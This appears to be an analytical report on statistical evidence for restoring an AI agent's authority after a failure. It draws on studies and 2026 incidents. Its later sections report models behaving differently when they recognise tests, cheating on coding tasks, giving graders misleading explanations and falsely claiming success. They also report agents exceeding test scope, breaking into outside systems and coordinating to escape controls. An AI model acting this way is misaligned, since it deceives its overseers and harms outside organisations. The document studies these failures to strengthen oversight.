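Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems. An agent's score on a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on the pass. The variation remained even when they set the models to always choose the most likely next token. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

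Their data also show that an agent's attempts at the same task are strongly correlated. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. If all problems were equally hard and attempts were independent, it would solve only 0.5% of them on all five attempts, but it solved 15.5%. A stronger agent solved 63.5% on an average attempt and 49.1% on all five, compared with the 10% predicted under the same assumptions.

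Many tasks lie between these extremes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues ran five agents five times each on 50 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, the result changed between pass, partial score and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the range was 27% to 42%. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of one coding agent gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a task on which one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 in three runs, although the researchers reset the software to the same state each time.

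Sediqin and colleagues estimated that differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in one agent's results. If the company's 300 repeated trials were as strongly correlated, they would provide as much information as 37 independent trials, and the bound would be 7.7%. These studies measured task completion. Safety failures are rarer and may cluster differently, but I know of no reason to expect them to be less correlated, since a badly worded scenario can mislead an agent every time it is run.

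Agents also respond differently when the wording or surroundings of a task change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times and rewriting its instructions in five equivalent ways. They also made tools fail at random and changed the format of their inputs and outputs. Over two years of releases, accuracy improved a great deal but reliability improved only a little. Most models handled the faults and format changes well, but some did much worse with reworded instructions, so if every trial uses the same polished instruction, the company learns little about how the agent handles a hurried message from a colleague.

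*ReliabilityBench* (2026) similarly separates consistency over repeated runs, tolerance of reworded instructions and recovery from tool faults, and warns that an agent can do well on one and badly on another. The company's testers should therefore include repeated tasks, reworded instructions and tool faults in the 299 trials, roughly as often as they occur in real work.

### Failures that come in bursts

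Trials can depend on one another even if every scenario is new. For example, a wrong note in the agent's memory could cause every task to fail until someone removes the note. A test run between such episodes would show no failures.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a simple model of this. The system fails on a share *p* of tasks overall, but after a failure, the chance that the next task also fails is *λ*. If *λ* equals *p*, the results are independent, and if *λ* is larger, failures come in bursts. The chance that *n* trials are all clean is

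(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

The table applies the model to an agent that fails on 1% of tasks.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing 299 trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | 591 |
| 90% | 73% | 2,956 |
| 100% | 99% | No number is enough |

A burst lasts 1/(1 − *λ*) tasks on average. If the average burst is ten tasks long, the same number of failures is grouped into a tenth as many bursts, so the test has to be about ten times longer to have the same chance of including one.

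Resetting the agent's files and memory between trials prevents bursts of failures during the test. But if nobody resets them in real use, the trials are less like the real work and miss failures that build up over time. The company could run some long sequences of tasks, letting the agent keep its notes from one task to the next, and count each sequence as one trial.

### When more clean trials lower confidence

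An assessor may be fairly sure that the trials are independent without being certain. Salako and Zhao include that doubt in the calculation by extending conservative Bayesian inference, the method that assumes the least favourable prior. As before, *θ* is the prior confidence that the agent meets its engineering goal *ε*, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the tolerance. Let *δ* be the probability that failures come in bursts. If *δ* is no larger than 1 − *θ*, the worst case assigns all of it to an agent just worse than the tolerance whose results never change during a test. That agent passes with probability 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>, however long the test is. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the agent meets the tolerance is then at least

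*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *δ*(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − *θ* − *δ*)(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>].

Suppose the company is 90% confident that its agent meets the goal of one failure in 1,000 tasks.

| Probability of bursts | Confidence after 100 clean trials | After 450 | After 3,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
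| 1% | 95.0% | 98.1% | 82% | 38% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 47% | 11% |

With a 1% doubt that the trials represent the agent's real work, confidence rises for about 450 trials and then falls towards zero. With a 5% doubt, confidence never reaches 95%, so the company can't meet its standard by testing alone.

A long run without failures can reduce confidence in the results. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 without a failure. An agent whose results never change during a test would do so easily, and so would any agent if the tasks were too easy or the checker missed failures. As the run gets longer, these explanations become more likely than the one the company hopes for.

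The agent might be far better than one failure in 1,000, which would also explain the clean run. The worst case in this calculation ignores that possibility because the company has stated no such belief, but the fall in confidence doesn't depend on the omission. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls even for assessors who state a full, continuous prior, if they give any probability at all to bursts. An assessor can avoid this by having some confidence that the software has no faults, which may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system but hardly for a language model.

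They conclude that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should look for other evidence before testing, because the tests would be futile. A few failures can help, because a failure followed by a long clean run shows that the results do change during the test and that the checker can detect at least some failures. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, although this takes many more trials.

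The company still has the original agent, which deleted the wrong files, and can check the trials by putting that agent through them. If the original also passes all 299, then the tasks are too easy, the checker is missing failures, or the original fails too rarely for 299 trials to reveal it. In each case, the modified agent's clean record is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the original fails several times, the company has some evidence that its trials can catch this kind of failure.

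### When a change should void earlier trials

A clean record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it, and Zhao and colleagues treat a move to a new environment like a new version. For an agent, the relevant change can be to the model, its instructions, its tools or the checker.

A new model version should void all earlier trials, even if it is better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models. On one coding benchmark, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The models always chose their most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the losses. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer versions gave harmful responses more often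 in some model families and less often in others. Sediqin and colleagues found Claude Opus 5.5 steadier than Opus 5 on one benchmark and less steady on the other.

Comparing average scores before and after an update won't reveal a small deterioration without many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, on their benchmark, detecting a change of two percentage points takes about nine full runs, and detecting a change of one point, the most the company tolerates, takes about 36.

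*RADE* (2026) instead proposes measuring how often two versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request, such as acting, refusing or asking a person. Engineers can then inspect the requests where the versions differ, though a difference isn't necessarily a failure. The company could also compare the files that each version leaves behind. Comparing versions doesn't shorten the test, however, because showing that they differ on at most 1% of tasks takes 299 comparisons without a difference. Adding that 1% to the old agent's 1% limit supports only a 2% limit for the new one.

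*Recursive Governance* (2026) requires the company to suspend the agent when the provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. Nobody can waive this for agents in the two highest tiers. A less disruptive option, where the provider allows it, is to keep using the old version while the new one goes through its trials.

Rewriting an agent's instructions should normally void its record too. The new instructions can affect every task, and by the earlier calculations, even a little doubt about whether they did harm is enough to require new trials.

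Changes to tools are harder to judge. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes three changes that don't affect what a tool does: outdated examples in its description, renamed inputs, and new tools with similar descriptions. The company can reasonably keep trials of tasks that never use a tool if only that tool has changed, but if engineers add a tool, they should discard trials of any task for which the agent might now choose it.

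A faulty checker affects every verdict it gives. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired some of its tasks, agents' average pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80%. On another, it fell from 53% to 37% because the old checker had been accepting wrong outputs. If the company saves the files from each trial, it can judge them again with a repaired checker instead of repeating the trials.

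Unannounced changes are the most awkward. *ProbeID* (2026) tracked a set of agent tools for 77 days and found that seven changed behavior while their servers' version numbers stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on the same named version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that the provider must have silently updated the model. That is plausible, but exact zeros in every run could also come from a fault in the experiment.

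*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same thing. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next, and the paper suggests a hidden change may be the cause. But agents vary so much between identical runs that a single new failure could equally be due to chance.

Clean records should therefore expire even if the company knows of no change. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend testing agents again over time, because databases, tools and interfaces change around them. The company could run 59 fresh trials each month, which would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure if the agent's failure rate had risen to 5%. If the rate had risen to only 2%, that chance would be 70%.

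Expiry makes very long tests impractical. In the staged plan, permission to delete files on shared drives requires 2,995 clean trials, or 30 weeks of ordinary work. If the model changes every few months, the agent will never finish, however well it behaves. The company would have to run most of those trials in sandboxes, or rely on controls that an update doesn't affect. Zhao and colleagues argue that if a separate safety system prevents most of a self-driving car's accidents, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while its machine-learning software changes. Backups that the agent can't reach could protect the company in a similar way, although a new model might still cause new kinds of harm that backups don't undo.

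### Rerunning the failed case and drawing new ones

Retesting a repaired agent on the task it failed checks whether the repair works on that task, but doesn't estimate how often the agent will fail in real use. If the modified agent cleared out old build files 299 times without failing, the company would know that it fails on that task at most 1% of the time. But if that task makes up 2% of real work and testers ran nothing else, the overall failure rate could still be as high as about 98%.

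Random sampling, by contrast, can miss the task that the agent failed. If that task comes up once in 500 real tasks, 299 random trials have only a 45% chance of including it, so the company could restore the permission without checking the repair. The company needs both random trials and tests of the failed task. *RADE* likewise recommends pairing a permanent set of old cases with a fresh set for each update.

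The number of times testers should rerun the failed case depends on how often the original agent fails it, so they should first run the original several times to estimate that rate. In the earlier example, the original failed 81% of the time, and three clean reruns were enough. If it fails only 20% of the time, testers need 14 clean reruns to bring an unrepaired agent's chance of passing them all below 5%. A single clean rerun would then be almost no evidence of a repair, because the original agent would pass four times out of five.

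Reruns of the failed task shouldn't count towards the 299. Engineers designed the repair around that task, so the agent's success on it is poor evidence about tasks they have never seen. The same is true of any variants they used while working on the repair. Someone else should draw the 299 tasks from recent work and not show them to the engineers until the trials are over. If the agent fails one and the engineers repair it again, that task can no longer count either, and the next 299 have to be new.

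## Whether the agent behaves the same when tested or reviewed

Even 299 new tasks drawn from the company's real work could give misleading results, because the agent may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. A record can also be clean partly because a reviewer stopped the agent's mistakes or a checker missed them.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives an example from a simulated pharmacy, where the model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was a "classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. It decided to report the problem but not to intervene.

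A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic used three further measures. It asked the model afterwards how likely the situation was to have been a test. It measured how closely the model's internal signals resembled those produced by prompts about testing. It also used another system to translate the signals into words, then counted how many of the descriptions referred to a test.

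All three measures showed high awareness of being tested in Anthropic's automated audit, in which one model sets up situations for another and observes its behavior. Awareness was lowest in situations built from real coding sessions. The measure based on resemblance showed little difference between these and real work, but the other two still showed a marked difference. The measures agreed only weakly, so none of them gives a reliable figure for how often the model knows it is being tested.

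Newer models seem to be more aware of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 received a high score for awareness in 43% of transcripts from the company's audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

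A high score means that internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. A model that recognised a test and carried on as usual would score lower, so Mythos 5.2 could have recognised well over 43% of the tests. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. The company with the file-deleting agent needs that information.

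### How much behaviour changes

Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by suppressing its internal signals associated with testing and observing how its behavior changes. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, suppression made that model more likely to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic again describes the changes as generally limited.

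Anthropic also suppressed Mythos 5's awareness of being graded during training. The model became less likely to announce that it was following instructions or to flag minor decisions as judgement calls. These changes were stylistic, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in harmful behaviour, but the experiment shows that a model can learn habits for its graders' benefit. Signs that the model was aware of being graded were much rarer when Anthropic's staff used it for real work.

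An experiment from outside the company found a much larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a coding task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

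This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If testing reduced the company's agent's failures in the same proportion, its real failure rate would be 34/7 times the rate in trials, or nearly five times as high. After 299 clean trials, the upper bound on the real rate would be 4.8% instead of 1%, and the company would need 1,454 clean trials to support its 1% limit.

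The 34% also came from a test, so the difference between a test and real work could be even larger. In peralice's wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with flaws nobody had planted, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. A company that chose between them using only the traps might think Fable 5.2 was much more honest.

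Experts sometimes disagree about whether a model has improved or has only recognised the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

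### When recognition does no harm

Recognising a test matters only if the agent then behaves differently. The model in the pharmacy recognised, or guessed, that it was in a test, but reporting a dangerous prescription would also be right in a real pharmacy. In the Mythos Preview results, the model refused to help with a darknet marketplace while its internal signals indicated a safety test, but according to the summary it refused on genuine ethical grounds. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and may say that it suspects a test.

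Many of an agent's failures are simple mistakes. If the company's agent deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstands "old build files", knowing about the test won't correct the misunderstanding. It might make the agent check more carefully, which would still bias the trials. But the bias would probably be smaller than in peralice's experiment, where the model could already avoid cheating and only had to choose to.

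Anthropic's experience with released models is also somewhat reassuring. The company says they have broadly behaved in use as its tests led it to expect, and it considers a sudden change between two similar models unlikely, though possible. This is the most relevant evidence because it comes from real use, but it is the developer's own summary, and models that broadly match expectations could still differ from them in ways that would matter to a company with a 1% limit.

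Believing that it is being tested can even make an agent behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An agent that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would avoid in ordinary work, and its trials would then make it look worse than it is. The company therefore can't assume that test results are always biased in the same direction.

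### What METR thought the evidence could establish

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed how much a developer can conclude from this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread harmful tendencies unknown to the company. The report bases this partly on Anthropic's tests, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It separately addresses harmful behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, the possibility that most concerns Anthropic.

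Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was probably low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

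METR's review was short and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although METR says Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. By then, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised the company's rating of the risk from very low to low because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

METR's agreement offers the company little reassurance. An agent with limited abilities can still delete the wrong folder. METR was also considering catastrophes, and a model that is very unlikely to cause one could still damage files on one task in 20.

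### Three explanations for a clean record

As a hypothetical example, suppose the engineers think there is an 80% chance that the repair worked and the agent will no longer fail. They see a 15% chance that the repair didn't work and leaves the agent failing on 1% of tasks, both in tests and in real work. The remaining 5% is the chance that the agent behaves well in tests but fails in real work.

The table updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule.

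| Explanation | Before the trials | Chance of 299 clean trials | After 299 clean trials | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair worked | 80% | 100% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| The agent still fails on 1% of tasks | 15% | 5% | 0.9% | Almost 0% |
| The agent behaves well only in tests | 5% | 100% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

The trials nearly rule out an ordinary failed repair. But before the trials, the engineers thought a successful repair was 16 times as likely as an agent that behaves well only in tests, and they still think so after 3,000 trials. No number of these trials can make the company 95% sure that the repair worked.

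The result depends heavily on the 5%, which nobody knows how to measure. If the engineers had put it at 1% and added the other 4 percentage points to the probability that the repair had worked, their confidence could have reached 98.8%. The company should therefore put less effort into lengthening the test and more into finding evidence that would look different if the agent behaved well only in tests.

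### Trials that look like real work

More realistic trials can provide that evidence even if the agent recognises most of them as tests. Suppose an agent that behaves well only in tests fails on 5% of the tasks it believes are real and recognises four out of five realistic trials. It would fail on 1% of the realistic trials. After the original 299 trials, another 31 clean realistic ones would raise the engineers' confidence in the repair to 95%, and another 299 would raise it to 99.7%.

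If the agent fails on a share *f* of the tasks it believes are real and recognises a share *r* of the trials as tests, it fails on *f*(1 − *r*) of the trials. Disguising the trials better therefore reduces the number needed. If the agent recognised 98% of trials instead of 80%, the company would need ten times as many trials to get the same evidence.

This assumes that the agent recognises harmless and risky trials as tests equally often, which is doubtful. Testers can easily make a request to rename a file look real, but a chance to do serious damage is harder to disguise because such chances seldom arise in ordinary work. Anthropic had a model rate how suspicious its audit situations seemed, since some would be implausible however well testers built them. Anthropic also speculates that a real event of that kind might seem so strange that the model would suspect a test then too, which could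 make some unrealistic tests more informative than they look.

The company has an advantage here because it is testing for an ordinary accident. Its testers can copy real folders, reuse the wording of real requests, and run the agent with the same tools and instructions it has at work. They should avoid putting an obvious trap in every trial, since peralice's results suggest that a model that behaves well around traps may behave badly elsewhere.

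A direct experiment is to run the same tasks with and without a line saying they are a test. The company should use the original agent, because an agent that passes every run both ways would show no difference. About 35 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Fable 5.2. If the line lowered the failure rate from 1% to 0.2%, the company would need about 1,500 runs of each kind, so the experiment is practical only on tasks the agent often fails. The experiment could also miss the effect if the agent recognised the tests without the line.

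### Unannounced checks and evidence from inside the model

The company can avoid most of these problems by checking the agent's real work after it is finished. It could let the agent delete files in folders with backups, and then it could compare the files before and after each task. The tasks are real, so the agent has no test to recognise. If the checks find no failures in 299 such tasks, the 1% bound applies to the agent's unattended behaviour, as long as its work stays the same and the checks catch every failure.

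If people do the checking, they might inspect only one task in ten, chosen at random after the work is done. The company would then need about 30 weeks to collect 299 inspected tasks. The agent might still behave better because it knows someone may check its work. That is acceptable as long as the checks continue, but if they stop, the company will again be unsure how the agent behaves when no one is checking.

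For irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer database, the company still has to rely on simulated tasks and on safeguards that work even if the agent misbehaves.

Internal signals could help with those actions. If an agent still behaved well in trials while researchers suppressed its awareness of testing, that would make it less likely that the agent behaves well only in tests. But Anthropic's measures of awareness often give conflicting results, and suppression may leave some awareness in place. Most companies use a model through its developer's service and have no access to its internal signals. They would have to rely on the developer's experiments, which may not cover the instructions and tools these companies use.

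### When the reviewer produces the clean record

While the company's agent waits to regain its permission, a person approves each command. Suppose the reviewer notices that the agent is about to delete the wrong folder and blocks the command. No files are lost, so someone who looked only at the files afterwards would record a clean trial, even though nobody will block such a command once the agent works alone.

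If an agent proposes something harmful in a share *q* of tasks and the reviewer stops a share *s* of those proposals, harm occurs in *q*(1 − *s*) of tasks under review and in *q* of tasks after the reviewer leaves. When the reviewer stops 90% of harmful proposals, restoring the agent's permission to act without review multiplies the rate of harm by ten.

If the company counts approvals instead of outcomes, a careless reviewer makes the agent look good. Weber and Taneja point out that a low rate of corrections may mean the agent is competent or the reviewer has stopped checking. The table gives the upper bound on *q* after 299 tasks for each way of counting.

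| Harmful proposals the reviewer stops | Bound from 299 approvals in a row | Bound from 299 tasks without harm, ignoring blocked proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 99% | 1.0% | No useful limit |

The best solution is to count a trial as failed if the reviewer blocks a harmful proposal or if harm occurs. The bound is then 1% however good the reviewer is, because every harmful proposal counts. This requires a record of every blocked proposal and an independent check of the files. The company should also have someone judge the blocked proposals, because an overcautious reviewer may reject harmless ones.

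Reviewers influence the record in less visible ways too. Someone who knows the agent is on probation may give it easier tasks or write clearer instructions. Blocking a command may also end the task early, so nobody learns what the agent would have done next. Letting the agent finish the task on a copy of the files would show this without putting the originals at risk.

If the company has to rely on approvals, it needs an estimate of *s*. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring how closely reviewers are paying attention and periodically planting errors for them to find. Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted commands. The 95% lower bound on *s* is 72%, so 299 approvals in a row support an upper limit of about 1.4% on the rate of harmful proposals, with 90% confidence overall. If a reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, the ten approvals in a row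 that Weber and Taneja criticise would not rule out any failure rate.

The planted commands have to be about as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes, or the estimate of *s* will be too high. The software must also block any planted commands that the reviewer approves. Reviewers who know about the planted commands will probably pay more attention, which is a benefit, but the estimate then applies only while the planting continues.

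### Failures that nobody detects

If the checker detects a share *d* of failures, an agent with failure probability *p* appears to fail on only *dp* of its trials. By the rule of three, the upper bound on *p* after *n* apparently clean trials is therefore about

3 / (*nd*).

| Share of failures detected | Upper bound after 299 apparently clean trials | Trials needed to support a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
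| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 332 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,497 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

The last row describes a checker that believes an agent that never admits failure. One developer tested two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, in a browser agent. Each model attempted each of four simple tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in total. After each run, a program compared the state of the web page with a success condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. In 91 runs, the agent reported that it had done the task when it had not. In five more, it ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion. The agent never reported that it had failed.

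The developer had seen the same problem in an earlier model, Llama 3.3. In 34 of 89 runs, it logged in to a website, clicked the link to log out and then reported a successful login. Agents sometimes admitted failure when the problem was obvious. After the developer cut off the session halfway through a login, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

These rates come from small models and a handful of tasks, so they are weak evidence about a stronger agent. But stronger models also make false reports. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos 5 said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. The checker should therefore look at the files and give no weight to the agent's own account.

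An agent's explanations can also mislead people who review an automated grader's verdicts. When peralice's grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the model's explanations made this look like a fault in the program. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference mattered. A reviewer in a hurry might have overturned a correct verdict.

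A checker can only find failures in the records it examines. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Its result is much more convincing, but still depends on the scan having flagged the right transcripts.

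The company can estimate *d* by planting failures for its checker, as it does for its reviewers. Testers might delete files in 50 ways, including on other drives and through shortcuts. If the checker finds 45 of the 50, the 95% lower bound on *d* is about 80%, and 299 apparently clean trials support a limit of about 1.25% on the failure rate. The estimate will be too high if the agent fails in ways the testers didn't think of, so someone other than the checker's designer should plant the failures. A second checker helps if it works differently, for example by comparing backups instead of reading the agent's log.

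If an agent fails less often in tests than in real work and the checker misses some failures, the two effects multiply. For example, if the agent fails a fifth as often in tests and the checker finds 80% of failures, the trials show only 16% of the real failure rate. The upper bound on that rate after 299 apparently clean trials is then 6.2%, and the company would need about 1,900 such trials to support its 1% limit. Checking the files after real work would remove the difference between tests and real work, and the company would need only about 370 apparently clean results.

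## What organisations required before restoring authority

Several organisations have had to decide whether to resume AI work after a serious failure. The reasons they published are mostly about new safeguards, and hardly ever about a run of clean trials. In the clearest cases, the work resumed but the agents had less authority than before.

### The UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, agents in the AISI test described earlier took harmful action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs and, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the first alert, on 28 July. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests.

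About nine weeks later, on 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. AISI had tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring of each test as it runs, and reviewed how it designs tests. It had presented these changes as lessons in August, but by October it was describing them as commitments it had made before resuming the riskiest tests. AISI itself decided to resume testing, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, another UK government body.

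The conditions called for changes but did not mention a number of clean runs. A short series of runs could have tested whether the changes helped. Mythos 5 had misbehaved in 21% of its runs, so if the changes had made no difference, the chance of 13 new runs of the same challenge all being clean would have been less than 5%. Showing a failure rate below 1% would have taken the usual 299 clean runs.

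Both figures assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent. Most of the harmful actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Clean runs after the changes would also have been hard to interpret, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't harm strangers through it. A clean run is therefore evidence that the barrier works, but little evidence of how the agent would behave without it.

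AISI had a partial diagnosis in August. The challenge was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so correcting the instructions could not have fully fixed the problem. On 23 October, three weeks after announcing that testing could resume, AISI published its study of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. Its staff may have known the main findings earlier. Even if they didn't, resuming before the study was finished was more reasonable because controls on internet access work whatever the cause of the misbehaviour.

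AISI also had new reason not to rely on newer models behaving better. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. By 1 December it was again publishing results from demanding tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

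AISI can restore its own tests, but it depends on developers to provide the models. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might not submit new models to AISI, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month.

### OpenAI's first restart

Also in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had stopped and restarted these tests days earlier.

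According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. Engineers took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents began using a different, previously unknown weakness, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

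OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message exchange or how much it mattered. They therefore approved a restart on the evidence that engineers had fixed one weakness, although the more general problem was that the agents kept looking for ways out.

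A trial run before the restart might not have revealed this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July, and that one of them set up the main message board the others later used to coordinate. If there were 20,000 agents, a random sample of 299 would have had only a 1.5% chance of including that one. Another agent might have done the same, so the chance of catching the problem was probably higher, but a clean sample would still have been weak evidence.

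The agents also influenced one another. About 1,200 eventually used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this, because there would have been no message board to draw it in.

The choice of tasks mattered just as much. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. A retest that used only tasks with known solutions could easily have found no problems.

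Testers would have had a much better chance of detecting the problem if they had counted attempts as failures. Wijk and colleagues report that many agents, usually those given impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. An unsuccessful attempt does no damage, but it is the same kind of evidence as a harmful command that a reviewer blocks.

### OpenAI's second and third restarts

OpenAI withdrew far more after it discovered the break-in. It blocked the test that had led to the failure, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

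OpenAI then resumed work one training or testing job at a time. Staff checked whether each job could safely resume under new controls, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests provided more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

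That last condition is the closest OpenAI came to asking for a record of good behaviour. But neither of its August posts gives the number of tests, the failure rate it would accept or the confidence it wanted. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was enough, and staff under pressure to continue could lower the standard without anyone noticing.

OpenAI tested some of its safeguards against the incident and reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is useful, but the engineers had already used what they learned from the incident to make the monitoring better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Like a successful rerun of a failed task, the result doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar failure.

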